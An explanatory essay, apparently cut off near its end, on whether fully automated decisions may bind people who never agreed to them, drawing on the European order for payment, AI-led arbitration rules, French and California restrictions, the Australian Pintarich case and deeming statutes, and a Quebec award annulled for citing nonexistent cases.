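# Should decisions that bind third parties ever be fully automated, and how often must a human take part?

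## What it means for an automated decision to bind someone who never agreed to it

Automated decision-making is the use of a computer program to settle questions that an official, a judge or an employee would otherwise settle, such as whether an applicant gets a loan, how much tax a household owes, or whether a seller must refund a buyer. Often the people concerned have agreed to it, at least on paper. Anyone who trades on eBay, for example, has accepted its terms. eBay decides about 60 million disputes a year, 90% of them without human intervention, according to Legal Cheek's *Public likely to accept AI-made decisions in time, says top judge* (2026). The article reports on a lecture that Sir Geoffrey Vos gave in Sydney as Master of the Rolls, the head of civil justice in England and Wales. A tax assessment or a court order, by contrast, binds people who have not agreed to it.

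Vos drew the same line. He doubted that courts could force a machine's judgment on unwilling parties, and he wanted legislation before any program replaced a judge. Lord Sales, deputy president of the UK Supreme Court, sounded more open. According to a Bulgarian news report, *AI искове, AI съдия* ("AI claims, AI judge"), he might come to accept automated rulings in low-value civil disputes, above all where the parties agree. He did not rule them out where one party objects. The disagreement is over whether a ruling that binds an objecting party can be legitimate when no human made it, and how often a human would have to take part.

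### Anna's claim against Ben

Anna, a carpenter in Vienna, says that Ben, who lives in Cologne, owes her 900 euros for a table. She files a standard form with a German court. A program checks the form and issues an order to pay. Ben does nothing for 30 days, so the order becomes enforceable. A second program attaches his bank account, ordering the bank to pay Anna from it, and the bank pays. Ben shares the account with his partner, who knows nothing about the table.

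Anna and Ben are invented, but most of the procedure is existing law. The European Union's *Regulation (EC) No 1896/2006* (2006) created a European order for payment for uncontested cross-border money claims. The court checks whether the application meets the formal requirements and whether the claim appears to be founded. It may automate this check, and according to a recital, a judge does not have to carry it out. The court must tell the defendant in the order that it relied solely on the claimant's information and did not verify it. If Ben files an opposition within 30 days of receiving the order, the case moves to ordinary civil proceedings, unless Anna has asked for it to end at that point. If he does not respond, Anna can enforce the order in every participating member state without a further check by the courts there. The example goes beyond the regulation's text because programs also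 issue the order and the attachment, so no human looks at the case between Anna's form and the bank's payment.

Anna chose the European order, since claimants can use national procedures instead. Ben is an unwilling party who receives notice and can object, but nobody asked him whether a program should examine the claim against him. The bank and the partner are not parties to the case.

The bank loses little, because it pays Anna what it would otherwise owe Ben. The partner may lose more. How much depends on the kind of joint account, at least under the German rules for provisionally freezing accounts. If Ben may draw on the account alone, a creditor can reach the money as if it were in Ben's own account, according to the German entry in the Europäisches Justizportal's *Europäischer Beschluss zur vorläufigen Kontenpfändung*. If both holders must sign, the freezing order has to name both.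 Once a creditor has attached a joint account, the bank must wait a month after service of the transfer order before it pays, and each holder can use that month to move a share, normally an equal one, to a separate account, according to Commerzbank's customer leaflet *Pfändungsschutzkonto allgemeine Informationen zum Kontopfändungsschutz*. Holders who owe nothing have the same right, according to IWW's *Das ist ab dem 1.12.21 bei der Pfändung eines Gemeinschaftskontos zu beachten*.

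Suppose the account holds 1,200 euros. If the partner moves 600 in time, Anna can collect at most the remaining 600. If the partner does not hear of the attachment or does not understand it, the bank can pay Anna the full 900, including 300 from the partner's half.

### Binding, enforceable, fully automated

Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell (2022) observed in *Guiding Principles for Automated Decision-Making in the EU* that EU law has no single concept of automated decision-making and no agreed vocabulary for it. The main terms therefore need defining.

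A decision is binding if it changes someone's legal rights or duties whether or not that person accepts it. The European Commission's *Are there restrictions on the use of automated decision-making?* similarly defines legal effects as an impact on a person's legal rights or legal status. Many harmful outputs are not binding in this sense. Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell gives the example of a seller who loses customers because a platform's algorithm ranks the shop lower. The lower ranking imposes no duty on anyone.

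A decision is enforceable if someone can carry it out by compulsion, for example by taking money from a bank account. A decision can become binding and enforceable at different times. Anna cannot enforce the order during the 30 days in which Ben can still oppose it.

A third party here is anyone bound by a decision who never agreed to the process that made it. Lawyers often use the term only for people outside the case, like Ben's partner. The wider sense includes Ben, because he too had no say in how the court would decide, although he could object and the bank and his partner could not.

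A fully automated decision is one that takes effect with no meaningful human involvement in that case. Statutes often call such a decision "solely automated", as Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) does. Involvement is meaningful only if the person has the authority, competence, information and time to change the outcome. Palmiotto (2024), in *When Is a Decision Automated?*, reports that EU guidelines exclude a person who simply accepts the program's output, and that courts and data protection authorities look at training, reporting lines and chains of approval to find out whether anyone really could have decided otherwise. Ben's payment order would therefore still be fully automated if a clerk clicked "approve" on several hundred such orders an hour. The programmers' work would not change this either, because they shaped every order the system will issue but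 took no part in Ben's case.

Most systems in use are harder to classify. Between 2015 and 2020, the UK Home Office sorted visa applicants into three risk levels with a tool that took nationality into account, and officials then examined some applications more closely than others. According to Palmiotto, when campaigners challenged the tool, the Home Office answered that the tool only allocated applications and did not decide them. Ferrari Zumbini (2026) would put such mixtures in a separate category, hybrid decisions, alongside human and automated ones. The category is a useful description, but it doesn't specify how much the human contributed in any one case, which is usually what the person affected wants to know.

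### Deciding, carrying out, and having the last word

When Ben's bank transfers the 900 euros, its software mechanically executes a decision already made, because the attachment has fixed who pays, how much and to whom. A decision answers a question that was open until then, in this case whether Ben has to pay Anna.

In *Automated decision-making or automated decision-execution?*, the practitioners Kalev and Vranjanin conclude that a program which follows a traceable flowchart never decides anything. They describe a website that accepts only credit cards issued in the United States. A machine turns the European customer away, but a human decided beforehand which cards to accept. They reason the same way about a filter that removes job applicants with less than three years' experience. In 2019, the data protection commissioner of Saxony took the opposite view of automated applicant filtering,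 even where the employer had set the criteria in advance.

The Saxon view fits Ben's case better. The card example is persuasive mainly because the stakes are so low. Legislators decided in general that creditors with overdue claims can obtain payment orders, but before the program ran, nobody had decided that Ben must pay Anna. Although its logic may be simple, the program was the first to apply the rule to him, and its output changed his position. The more useful test is whether anyone had already decided the particular person's case.

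It also matters whether a program follows written rules or has learned from data. In a rule-based program, people write every condition in advance, such as whether the amount is specific, whether the due date has passed, and whether the parties live in different member states. Anyone with access to the rules can trace why an order came out as it did, and the law treats such programs more leniently in several fields of state administration. Developers of a learning system instead give it many past cases, and it adjusts itself until its outputs match them, so no person wrote down the rule it applies. The EU's AI Act bases its definition of an AI system on this feature, that the system infers from its input how to generate an output. The European order for payment procedure could use both kinds. A rule-based program can check the formal requirements, but whether a claim "appears to be founded"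 is a judgment that a court might be tempted to hand to a system trained on thousands of earlier claims.

It also matters whether the decision is the first or the final one on the question. In a 2026 Edinburgh lecture, Vos accepted that a government may use AI to set the amount of someone's pension (Courts and Tribunals Judiciary, 2026). He treated final judicial decisions differently because they are a person's last chance to assert their rights. On this view, the pension program is tolerable partly because its decisions can be challenged before a human judge. Ben's order starts as a first decision, since a timely objection takes the case to an ordinary court. If he misses the deadline, the order becomes nearly final, because the regulation then allows review only in exceptional circumstances and rules out a second opportunity to oppose the claim. An order that nobody checked can therefore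 become final because the recipient did not object, even if he never understood the letter.

### Whom a decision reaches

Lawyers distinguish judgments that bind only the parties from judgments that bind everyone. In *Pattni v. Ali* (2006), a dispute over who owned the shares in a duty-free business, the Privy Council limited the second kind to rulings that settle a thing's status or ownership against everyone. The Kenyan judgment in that case settled only what the buyer and the sellers owed each other, so a third party with an earlier claim to the shares could still have pursued it. Anna's order likewise determines a debt between two people.

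Other decisions bind everyone by their nature. Once an office grants a patent, nobody in the country may make the invention without permission, including inventors who never knew of the application. A registered title to land binds every later buyer and neighbour. A declaration of insolvency typically stops creditors from collecting on their own. The Privy Council put a bankruptcy order in neither of its two classes of judgment, because the order's purpose is to set up collective enforcement against the debtor's property, but it still binds creditors who were absent from the proceedings.

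Courts are wary of judgments that bind people who were not parties to the case. An English judge quoted in the Court of Appeal's *Ward v Savill* (2021) warned that, outside exceptional cases, such a judgment would bear "the clear hallmark of injustice", because it binds people who may have had neither notice nor a hearing. According to the Privy Council, a judgment made simply by the parties' consent does not bind the world. If two neighbours agreed to let a program decide who owns a strip of land, their agreement would not bind the bank that holds a mortgage on it.

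*Ward v Savill* also illustrates the position of Ben's partner. Sixty-five investors had put about £18.4 million into fraudulent film schemes. They sued the promoters, who did not defend the case, and obtained declarations that the money still belonged to the investors. They then sued one promoter's wife, claiming that her London house represented their money, and wanted to rely on the declarations against her. The courts refused because she had not been a party to the earlier case, so the investors had to prove each element of their claim afresh. The judge at first instance accepted that a judgment may affect an outsider in some way, but held that this does not make it proof against her.

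The same holds for Ben's partner. Anna's order proves nothing against the partner about the table or about whose money is in the account. It affects the partner only at enforcement, when the attachment covers a shared balance. The partner, who had no part in the case, then has to act within the month.

### How often a human takes part

There are three main answers to the question of the human role, and they would treat Ben differently.

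| Human role | Who looks at Ben's case | When | At whose initiative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory | A judge or court officer, as in every other case | Before the order takes effect | Nobody has to ask; the law requires it |
| Optional (review on request) | A judge or court officer, but only if Ben objects | After the program has issued the order | Ben's |
| Occasional ("non-systematic") | A court officer, if Ben's case is among those selected | Before or after the order takes effect | The court's, through a random draw, a trigger or an officer's own choice |

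The judiciary of England and Wales has adopted the mandatory answer for its own work. According to Legal Cheek's *Judiciary gives AI cautious thumbs-up (but draws line at robot judges)* (2026), a position statement of October 2026 requires the responsible judge to review, verify and approve every AI output used in judicial work. The European order for payment, in the automated form that Anna uses, comes close to the optional answer, but Ben's objection starts new proceedings rather than a review of the program's work.

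"Non-systematic" human involvement means that a person does not take part in every case, but it can still follow a plan. A court that picks one order in fifty at random for human review, or sends every claim above a set amount to an officer, has a plan it can publish and defend.

ETIAS, the EU's travel authorisation system for visitors who need no visa, is an example of selection by trigger. As Palmiotto describes its regulation, the system automatically issues an authorisation when its checks against databases, a watchlist and risk profiles produce no hit. If there is a hit, officials in a member state decide the application. No traveller is refused without a human decision, but most approvals may receive no human review. Payment orders are harder to divide into favourable and unfavourable outcomes, because the same order that favours Anna takes Ben's money.

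## Consent: why agreeing to a machine's ruling differs from having it imposed

If Anna and Ben had both asked a program to decide who was right about the table, few people would object to it ruling for Anna. Even many who dislike the payment order, which Ben never asked for, would not object. In his Sydney lecture, *The implications of the development of artificial intelligence on the judiciary*, Vos (2026) saw no objection in principle to competent commercial parties agreeing to a machine's decision, despite his doubts about imposing one on unwilling parties.

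The argument behind this position has three premises:

1. People may choose the method for settling their own dispute.
2. If both sides choose a machine, their choice gives its ruling authority between them.
3. Their choice gives the ruling no authority over anyone who did not share in it.

People seem free to choose how to settle their own claims. Anna could forgive Ben's debt or toss a coin with him for it, so it would be odd to forbid them to let a program decide. However, a coin toss leaves them with only a private bargain. In an arbitration, a private tribunal chosen by the parties makes a binding decision, called an award, which the winner can ask a court to enforce against the loser's property. If the state is to enforce a ruling, it has some reason to ask how the ruling was made.

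A bigger gap in the argument is that its premises show only that consent cannot justify an imposed machine ruling. Something else might justify it, so it doesn't follow that courts should not impose one. Ben never consented to the human judges in Cologne either, but their judgments still bind him. Anyone who accepts a human judgment against an unwilling party but rejects a machine's must therefore also show that human judges have some authority that machines lack.

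Vos took that premise from existing law. Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights guarantees a hearing by an independent and impartial tribunal, and he thought an AI could probably never be one, though he said some disagree. He demanded legislation before a program replaces a judge, even where both sides to an injury claim would like an AI to assess the damages in minutes. Agreement therefore permits private arbitration by AI more easily than an automated court. He left open what a legislature should do, and whether it should keep a final appeal to a human judge in every case. He thought it quite likely that people would come to accept machine rulings at first instance in small disputes, for economic reasons.

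### The AI Arbitrator, step by step

The American Arbitration Association (AAA), a not-for-profit body that administers private arbitrations, has built a service based on consent to AI. On 3 November 2025, it opened its AI Arbitrator to two-party construction disputes that an arbitrator can decide on documents alone (AAA, *AAA-ICDR® AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases*, 2025).

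The American Arbitration Association's *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2026), in force since 18 February 2026, require the claimant to file online, agree to the process and pay 2,500 dollars. If no earlier contract provides for AAA arbitration, the claimant must also submit an agreement to arbitrate signed by both parties. The respondent then has ten business days to agree. If the respondent refuses, the association refunds the claimant and, if an earlier contract provided for AAA arbitration, moves the case to its traditional procedure.

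Once both parties agree, the claimant has ten business days to submit arguments and evidence, the respondent has ten to answer, and the claimant has ten more to reply. The AI summarises the claims, exhibits and legal authorities, and the parties can comment on the summaries. The AI also picks a human arbitrator from the association's roster, and either party may object to the choice on grounds such as bias.

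The AI next analyses the key issues, takes the arbitrator's feedback and drafts an award with brief reasons. The arbitrator may approve, edit or rewrite any part of the draft before signing. The award is due within five business days after the deadline for the parties' comments. After that, the arbitrator can correct typing or arithmetic errors but cannot reopen the decision, and the winner can have a court enter judgment on the award. The parties can agree at the start that the award will be only advisory.

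The developers trained the system on more than 1,500 past construction awards and refined it with expert input, according to Bloomberg Law's *American Arbitration Association Introduces AI Settlement Tool* (2025). On its current *AI Arbitrator* page, the American Arbitration Association puts the savings at 35 to 45% of the cost and 20 to 25% of the time. It has also projected that a typical small case will take 30 to 45 days instead of 60 to 75, according to a February 2026 article on the legal news site Mondaq. That would be a cut of 40 to 50%, about twice the time saving the association reports from early results.

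The service grew during 2026. In March, the American Arbitration Association (2026) announced a Resolution Simulator, which gives one side a non-binding forecast of how an arbitrator might decide. In May, the AI Arbitrator still took only construction claims of up to 25,000 dollars, and disputes between health insurers and care providers were the next planned field, according to the National Law Review's *The AI Arbitrator Is Here* (2026). By December, it also took commercial cases. Filing costs a tenth of a 25,000-dollar claim and more than the price of Anna's table, so the process is of little use for the smallest disputes.

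It is doubtful that the AI Arbitrator produces a machine's ruling at all, because a human signs every award and may rewrite it. The process is fully automated only if that review is not meaningful in practice. The American Arbitration Association does not rely on consent alone to justify the process. In *The AAA® AI Arbitrator*, published in June 2026, it credits human judgment with giving the process its legitimacy. Parties who opt in are consenting to an award that a machine drafts and a human checks, so their willingness is little evidence of whether consent could support an award that nobody had checked.

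### eBay's disputes

eBay comes closer to that case. Vos's figures, which he passed on as something "we are told", imply that about 54 million disputes a year end without any human intervention, more than three every two seconds. He added that eBay decides its disputes within 24 hours, and took the figures as a sign that people already accept some machine decisions happily.

The numbers are better evidence of use than of acceptance. Sellers agree to eBay's terms when they join, long before any dispute, and can avoid its dispute process only by selling elsewhere. The AAA asks both parties to consent in each case, and a party who refuses can still have a human arbitrator.

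eBay's users, however, usually consent to less. The loser of a dispute typically loses the price of one item, and the company can refund a buyer through its own systems without going to court. An AAA arbitration award can become a court judgment, enforceable against the loser's assets. It is reasonable to ask for clearer consent when the consequences are heavier, so a click may not be enough for a dispute over a roof, even if it is enough for one over a pair of shoes.

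### When consent is real

Consumers rarely negotiate the clause that sends their disputes to arbitration. They accept it with the rest of the contract when they open an account or order a kitchen. In the United States, the American Arbitration Association's consumer rules apply whenever such a contract names the association as provider, according to the National Consumer Law Center.

An older arbitration clause does not opt anyone into the AI Arbitrator, as the National Law Review points out. Each party must agree separately, which is a real safeguard. But a respondent who refuses the AI Arbitrator may still be unable to go to court, because the older clause still requires some form of arbitration.

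The safeguard would weaken if companies wrote AI arbitration into their standard terms. The law firm Travers Smith named consumer contracts among the likely areas for the AAA's expansion, because they generate large numbers of similar disputes. A customer who has to accept an AI arbitrator to get a phone contract has formally consented but had no real say in the choice of arbitrator.

Section 617 of the Austrian Code of Civil Procedure, which predates AI arbitration, lets a business and a consumer validly agree to arbitration only once their dispute has arisen. If Anna had printed an arbitration clause on her order form, it would not oblige Ben to arbitrate before a tribunal in Vienna. Once the dispute has arisen, Ben knows how much money is at stake and what he wants to argue, and he no longer has to accept the clause to get his table.

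Agreed and imposed procedures also differ in the effect of silence. Under the AAA's rules, the timetable for submissions starts only once the respondent has agreed, so a respondent who ignores the invitation has not consented. Under the European order for payment procedure, Ben's silence makes the order enforceable. A failure to object may justify closing a case, since courts could hardly work otherwise. But it is not consent, because Ben may have been in hospital or mistaken the letter for a scam.

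### When consent is informed

Vos required consent to be free and "fully informed". For the AI Arbitrator, much of the information comes from the American Arbitration Association's *Digital Dispute Resolution Center™* (2025), the terms that a user accepts by ticking a box and clicking "Continue". They are more candid than most online terms. They warn that the AI may generate incorrect, incomplete, outdated or biased information, and that the association does not monitor its output in real time. They also say that the human arbitrator may disregard the output, and they tell users who prefer the traditional process to log out.

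Users may still find it hard to know what they are agreeing to. Under the rules, both parties consent to the AI making "a preliminary decision". The terms describe the same output as informational and non-determinative, and the association's website denies that the AI decides cases. But the law firm Mayer Brown (2025) said the tool would "decide outcomes in certain types of cases". The wording matters because a draft award can influence the arbitrator, who has to find reasons to depart from it.

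The parties never see that draft. They can see and correct the AI's summaries of the case, but its analysis of the key issues and its proposed award go only to the arbitrator, as the American Arbitration Association confirms. The loser therefore cannot tell whether the arbitrator rewrote the draft or signed it unchanged. Travers Smith suggested that parties would want to know, case by case, whether human review had confirmed or overturned the AI's decision. Even publishing how often arbitrators change the AI's proposed result would help. If they changed it in one case in five, a party would know that review affected outcomes. A rate near zero would mean either that the system was very good or that arbitrators were reviewing its drafts very passively.

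In Mealey's International Arbitration Report's *International Arbitration Experts Discuss The Use Of An AI Arbitrator*, Omer Er, a New York arbitration lawyer, calls for rules, which the parties cannot waive, requiring arbitral institutions to disclose how far the AI was involved and what data it was trained on. He argues that past awards contain biases, and that a system trained on them may suppress legal arguments that did not appear in the earlier cases. A contractor with an ordinary claim for unpaid invoices has little to fear from this, but one with a new legal argument might do better to refuse an AI arbitrator.

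A party can ask colleagues about a human arbitrator and object to the appointment, and the arbitrator must disclose interests and relationships that might raise doubts, though nobody can know exactly how that person will reason. The AAA's rules contain no equivalent procedure for objecting to the AI. A party who has second thoughts also can't simply leave, because a case comes off the platform only if both parties agree, it turns out to involve more than two parties, or the association finds it unsuitable.

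Requiring parties to understand how the system works is probably too high a standard for fully informed consent, since few litigants understand how judges work either. A workable standard would require telling parties what the machine does, how often it errs in cases like theirs, how often humans correct it, and what they can do about a wrong result. In its documents, the AAA is somewhat inconsistent about what the machine does but clearly explains what a party can do about a wrong result. It warns of error and promises correction, but doesn't tell the user who clicks "Continue" how often either occurs.

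### Whether a court must enforce the award

Suppose that Anna and Ben did agree, after the quarrel began, to a fully automated arbitration in Vienna. The program awards Anna 900 euros, and Ben does not pay. Anna asks a German court to enforce the award under the New York Convention of 1958, a treaty in which more than 170 states have agreed to recognise and enforce foreign arbitral awards.

The German court will not rehear the argument about the table. It may refuse enforcement only on grounds listed in the convention. Ben can try to prove, for example, that the arbitration agreement was invalid, that he was not given proper notice or could not present his case, or that the tribunal was not composed as the parties had agreed. The court can also refuse without being asked if German law does not allow arbitration of such a dispute, or if enforcement would violate German public policy. Vos expected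 this last ground, in Article V(2)(b), to make machine awards somewhat less attractive. He noted that the domestic arbitration laws of New South Wales and the United Kingdom contain similar grounds for challenging awards.

Article I(2) of the convention refers to awards "made by arbitrators", so Ben can also argue, as the Mondaq article describes, that a program is not an arbitrator. The human signature in the AAA's system weakens this objection, though according to the article, it may not remove the risk altogether. Anna's award has no such signature. As of May 2026, according to the National Law Review, no court had assessed whether an award from an AI-assisted process is enforceable, although a Quebec court annulled an award in 2026 in a case about an arbitrator's use of AI.

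The fullest scholarly defence of Anna's position is Eidenmueller and Varesis's *What is an Arbitration?* (2020). They start from the function of arbitration, which is to give parties a private way to get a legally binding decision without going to court. Human arbitrators ran that process in the twentieth century because nobody else could. Once machines can perform the same tasks, they argue, the law should permit it, since the concept of arbitration doesn't require human control or even human input. They think the New York Convention can accommodate awards made by machines. In a shorter version of the same title for an Oxford law blog (2020), they urge states to let parties choose unless there are compelling reasons for a mandatory rule. Broyde and Mei reach a similar conclusion for the United States in *Don't Kill the Baby! The Case for AI in Arbitration* (2024), reading the Federal Arbitration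 Act as leaving the choice of an AI arbitrator to the parties.

Walters, in *Robots replacing human arbitrators*, is less optimistic about current law. He compared the arbitration laws of eleven jurisdictions with a reputation for being friendly to arbitration, including Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States, and found that none clearly provides for a robot arbitrator, though this falls short of a prohibition. The drafters mostly assumed arbitrators would be human, so a court would have to decide whether the law covers a program, and courts in different countries may well disagree. Eidenmueller and Varesis make the stronger argument about the concept, but Anna can't rely on it to predict what a court in Cologne would do.

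Their argument also doesn't support imposing machine rulings. They hold that arbitration is consensual and that a tribunal's decision is binding because the parties appointed the tribunal. On that account, a program could not bind Ben unless he had agreed to let it decide.

Some parties may never need a court to enforce an award. Lehmann, in *The New York Convention's Borderline*, notes the view that the whole discussion is moot because new technologies can enforce their own results. One example is a smart contract, a program that moves money once a set condition is met. If Ben had paid the 900 euros into such a contract beforehand, an award for Anna could release the money to her directly. The German court would then have no reason to examine the award unless Ben sued to get the money back. Self-enforcement thus removes a public check, which makes the quality of the original consent more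 important.

### Two laws that limit the choice

A March 2019 statute reforming the French justice system restricted the parties' choice. An online conciliation, mediation or arbitration service may not rely solely on algorithmic or other automated processing of personal data. If a service uses such processing, it must tell the parties explicitly, obtain their express consent, and explain the rules of the processing to any party who asks. Consent is therefore necessary under French law but not sufficient. An online service could offer something like the AI Arbitrator, provided that the human arbitrator really contributes, but it could not offer the wholly automated arbitration that Anna and Ben chose. Because the restriction refers to personal data, it may not cover some disputes between companies, though a case file with no names in it would be unusual.

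California's rule goes further in one respect than the French ban on services with no human in them, because it applies even to a human arbitrator who hands over only part of the work. Senate Bill 574 became law on 30 September 2026, according to CalMatters' *SB 574* (2026). Under the wording that ComplexDiscovery reported in August, an arbitrator may not delegate "any part of their decision-making process" to a generative AI tool. The law firm Farella Braun + Martel's *SB 574 Advances* (2026) confirmed in September that the ban on delegation was still in the bill.

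The law firm Reed Smith (2026), commenting on an early version of the bill, concluded that it would keep the AI Arbitrator out of arbitrations based in California. The AAA can answer that its arbitrators delegate analysis and drafting but keep the decision. The bill leaves some room for that answer because it requires the arbitrator to take full responsibility for the award regardless of AI assistance, according to GovBuddy's *SB 574* (2026), which implies that some assistance is lawful. But the AAA's own rules have the AI make a "preliminary decision", which sounds very much like part of a decision-making process.

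Both laws count against the simplest form of the consent argument, that any method is acceptable if both sides want it. A defender of that argument can call the laws paternalistic, and for two well-advised companies that objection is partly fair. It is weaker when one side wrote the terms and the other clicked to accept them, and a legislature cannot easily tell the two situations apart in advance. The Austrian approach seems better targeted because it protects consumers by regulating the moment of agreement and leaves businesses free to choose.

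### When others share the assets

An award can also affect people who never consented. Suppose the German court enforces Anna's award and she attaches the joint account, which holds 1,200 euros. Ben's partner is then in the same position as under the payment order, with a month to move 600 euros and up to 300 euros to lose, because Ben's consent changed only his own position.

The partner accepted the risk of Ben's real debts by sharing an account with him, since Ben could have emptied it himself or run up a debt at cards. It is less convincing to say that the partner also accepted the risk of the program wrongly finding that Ben owed money, because only Ben chose to run that risk. A human arbitrator's error would cost the partner just as much, so the complaint is specific to machines only if they make more errors or their errors are harder to correct.

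The law of enforcement has to protect the partner, through notice, time and the chance to separate the shares. Those safeguards apply whoever made the award, and their justification cannot depend on Ben's agreement. If a program also issues the attachment, the partner is strictly a third party to a fully automated decision, which Anna and Ben could not have authorised.

The AAA avoids part of this problem by accepting only two-party cases. Outsiders can still be affected, because a judgment on the award allows ordinary enforcement against the loser's property, including property that others share. An award could also harm the loser's other creditors. If Ben were close to insolvency, he and Anna could agree to arbitrate an inflated or invented debt so that she could collect before everyone else. Under the AAA's rules, both the AI and the human arbitrator consider only what the parties submit,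 and neither Ben nor Anna would have any reason to mention the other creditors.

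## Whether a machine's output is a decision, and whose decision it is

A court or a tax office can bind people without their agreement because the law gives it that power, but the law gives each power to a particular person or body. Australian tax legislation allows "the Commissioner" to waive interest on unpaid tax, and a European order for payment has to come from a court. Under the rule against delegation, an old rule of public law, the holder of such a power may not hand it to someone else unless the law permits it. A council that licenses taxis, for example, cannot leave the choice of drivers to a taxi company.

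If a program issues the order against Ben and no judge or clerk considers his case, the order bears the court's name, but it is doubtful that the court has used its power. Perhaps the program decided, although nobody had authorised it to. Perhaps nobody decided anything, and Ben can safely ignore the document. Or the law may treat the output as the court's own decision, however it was produced.

### The letter in *Pintarich*

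In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), the government argued before the Federal Court of Australia that nobody had made a decision. Joseph Pintarich had filed several years of tax returns late and owed about 1.16 million dollars, of which roughly 335,000 was interest. In November 2014, his accountant asked the tax office to waive all the interest. Mr Celantano, an officer in Hobart, received the request and discussed it with both men. He meant to collect the tax first and consider the interest later, but Pintarich may well have understood that one lump sum would settle everything.

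Celantano then typed some details into a template for bulk letters. The system produced a letter in the Deputy Commissioner's name, agreeing to accept 839,115.43 dollars by 30 January 2015 as a payout figure that included interest. This was about 318,000 dollars less than the original debt. The letter went out before Celantano had read it, and he could not later explain how it came to include the sentence about interest. Relying on the letter, Pintarich borrowed from his bank and paid on the last day. In May 2016, the tax office agreed to waive only a very small part of the interest. Both sides accepted that if the letter was already a decision on the interest, the later decision was invalid.

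Two of the three judges ruled against Pintarich, although they agreed with him that the letter, read naturally, promised that the payment would clear the whole debt. They held that a decision to waive interest requires both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward expression of that conclusion. Celantano had reached no conclusion about the interest, and he wrongly believed that he needed a senior officer's approval to waive more than $75,000. According to AUSPUBLAW's *Automated Processes and Administrative Law* (2018), the first judge to hear the case had also found no sign of deliberation, assessment or analysis by an authorised officer.

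The majority in *Pintarich* took its two elements, a mental process and an outward act, from a case about a refugee tribunal. A tribunal member had signed his decision and handed it to the registry, and later that day the applicant's adviser sent in more arguments. Nobody doubted that the member had made up his mind, so the court only had to settle whether it was too late for him to change it. In *Pintarich*, the outward act was complete but the mental process was missing. The majority saw no reason not to apply the same description of a decision, though it accepted that the description might not suit every issue.

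Justice Kerr dissented. He asked whether the officer had acted within the agency's normal practices and whether the world at large would understand the result as a decision. The letter was a decision on that test. He compared it to a letter that an officer dictates, a typist gets wrong and the officer signs without checking. The officer could not later disown such a letter. Court orders also stand until someone corrects or overturns them, even if they do not express what the judge intended. He added that departments already relied on automated systems to make decisions in bulk, with humans involved only on review, so the expectation that a decision involves a mental process might soon be out of date.

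Kerr's dissent is more convincing on the practical consequences. The majority admitted that the outcome might seem unfair, but expected such cases to be rare because letters seldom differ from what an officer has concluded. In a fully automated procedure, no officer reaches a conclusion for the letter to match. Kerr also pointed out that the bank lent money after seeing the letter, and might not have otherwise. Requiring a human conclusion, which might seem to protect people from machines, thus let an agency go back on its word, possibly at the expense of a bank that had no part in the case.

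The ruling is weaker authority on automated decisions than it may look, because the template did not assess anything, so the letter was closer to a typing error than to the output of a program that assesses requests. The tax office could also have argued that it had made an invalid decision, which it was entitled to remake, but it chose not to. It would then have had to show what was legally wrong with the decision, not just that nobody had thought about it. Pintarich also argued that the letter bound the tax office as a contract or a promise, but raised this too late for the court to consider.

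According to the Tax Institute (2018), the High Court refused to hear a further appeal in October 2018. The institute's commentator found the debate over whether a decision existed intellectually engaging but of practically no help in running a modern tax system.

### Deeming statutes and Australian reform

A parliament can solve the problem in *Pintarich* by enacting a deeming provision, which treats a computer's output as an official's decision. Since 2001, Australia's social security legislation has allowed the head of the department to arrange for computer programs to make decisions. The Attorney-General's Department's *Use of automated decision-making by government* (2024) counted 46 instances of primary legislation that authorise automated decisions, in fields that include migration, biosecurity and aged care. Kerr cited one such provision on the registration of business names, which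 treats a program's decision as the agency's.

The Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Instructor Guidance Note* (2026) sets out the usual design of such a provision. A program needs express legislative authority to make an administrative decision under a statute. The provision must also nominate, by position or title, someone with ultimate responsibility, typically by treating the program's decision as that person's. This is usually the minister or the head of the agency. The guidance calls for "a natural person" but also accepts an agency with its own legal personality, in which case the provision need not name a human.

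If Parliament had authorised a program to decide on interest waivers, and the program had granted Pintarich's, the tax office could not have objected that no officer had made up his mind. A letter template would probably still fall outside such a provision, because nobody had arranged for it to decide anything. Deeming therefore works better for systems that an agency openly uses to make decisions than for software that settles a question by accident.

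Parliament added these provisions one at a time, and their safeguards vary widely. In July 2023, the royal commission on Robodebt, an unlawful automated scheme for recovering welfare debts, recommended a consistent legal framework. The government began consulting on one in November 2024 and announced in July 2026 that the Attorney-General would lead the work, according to iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making*. The framework still did not exist on 7 September, when Kate Chaney MP introduced her own bill, described in her *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026). For high-risk decisions, the bill would require human oversight and a power to override the program. It would also give people a right to fast review.

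Automation has meanwhile moved ahead of the framework. On 19 August 2026, the Australian Parliament passed a law on the National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS), which pays for support for people with permanent and significant disabilities. According to the NDIS (2026), computers may carry out some administrative actions, including processing claims and payments, while people will continue to make decisions that are complex, discretionary or require judgement. Parliament's *Revised Explanatory Memorandum* (2026) reports about 660,000 claims a day. At that volume, requiring an official's mental process for every decision would be unworkable, at least for routine payments.

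The bill as introduced went well beyond routine payments, providing for programs whose operation involves exercising a discretion, making an evaluative judgment or forming a state of mind. In *Inquiry into the National Disability Insurance Scheme Amendment*, Brennan, Sacher and Santow (2026) said that, as far as they knew, this explicit authority to automate discretionary decisions was unprecedented in Australian law. They wanted any such provision to specify which officers were legally responsible. As the reference to a state of mind shows, Parliament can deem a program's output to have the same legal effect as an official's being satisfied that a claimant needs support, even if no official has read the claim.

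People may also have trouble finding out that a deeming provision applies to them. An Australian information commissioner's review of 23 agencies with authority to automate decisions found that only four disclosed that they do so, according to IDM's *Agencies Fail Transparency Test on Decision Systems*. From 10 December 2026, privacy policies must include key details about automated decision-making, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Automated Decision Making* (2025). That should help people who read privacy policies, but someone who receives a letter over an official's name may still not know whether an official or a program decided the case.

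### The Quebec arbitrator who cited invented cases

An arbitrator's power is also personal, but it comes from the parties. In a dispute decided in Montreal, a clinic claimed millions from a public health institution and lost, according to Taylor Wessing (2026). The clinic's side then showed that the award cited court decisions and legal sources that did not exist. The law firm Gluckstein describes three citations that led to completely different judgments. These were the only authorities the arbitrator cited for his own reasoning, and his other citations appeared in summaries of the parties' arguments.

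The Quebec Superior Court annulled the award on 22 April 2026 (2026 QCCS 1360). It gave the parties 60 days to choose a new arbitrator, according to Law360's *AI Hallucinations Kill Montreal Arbitrator's Decision* (2026).

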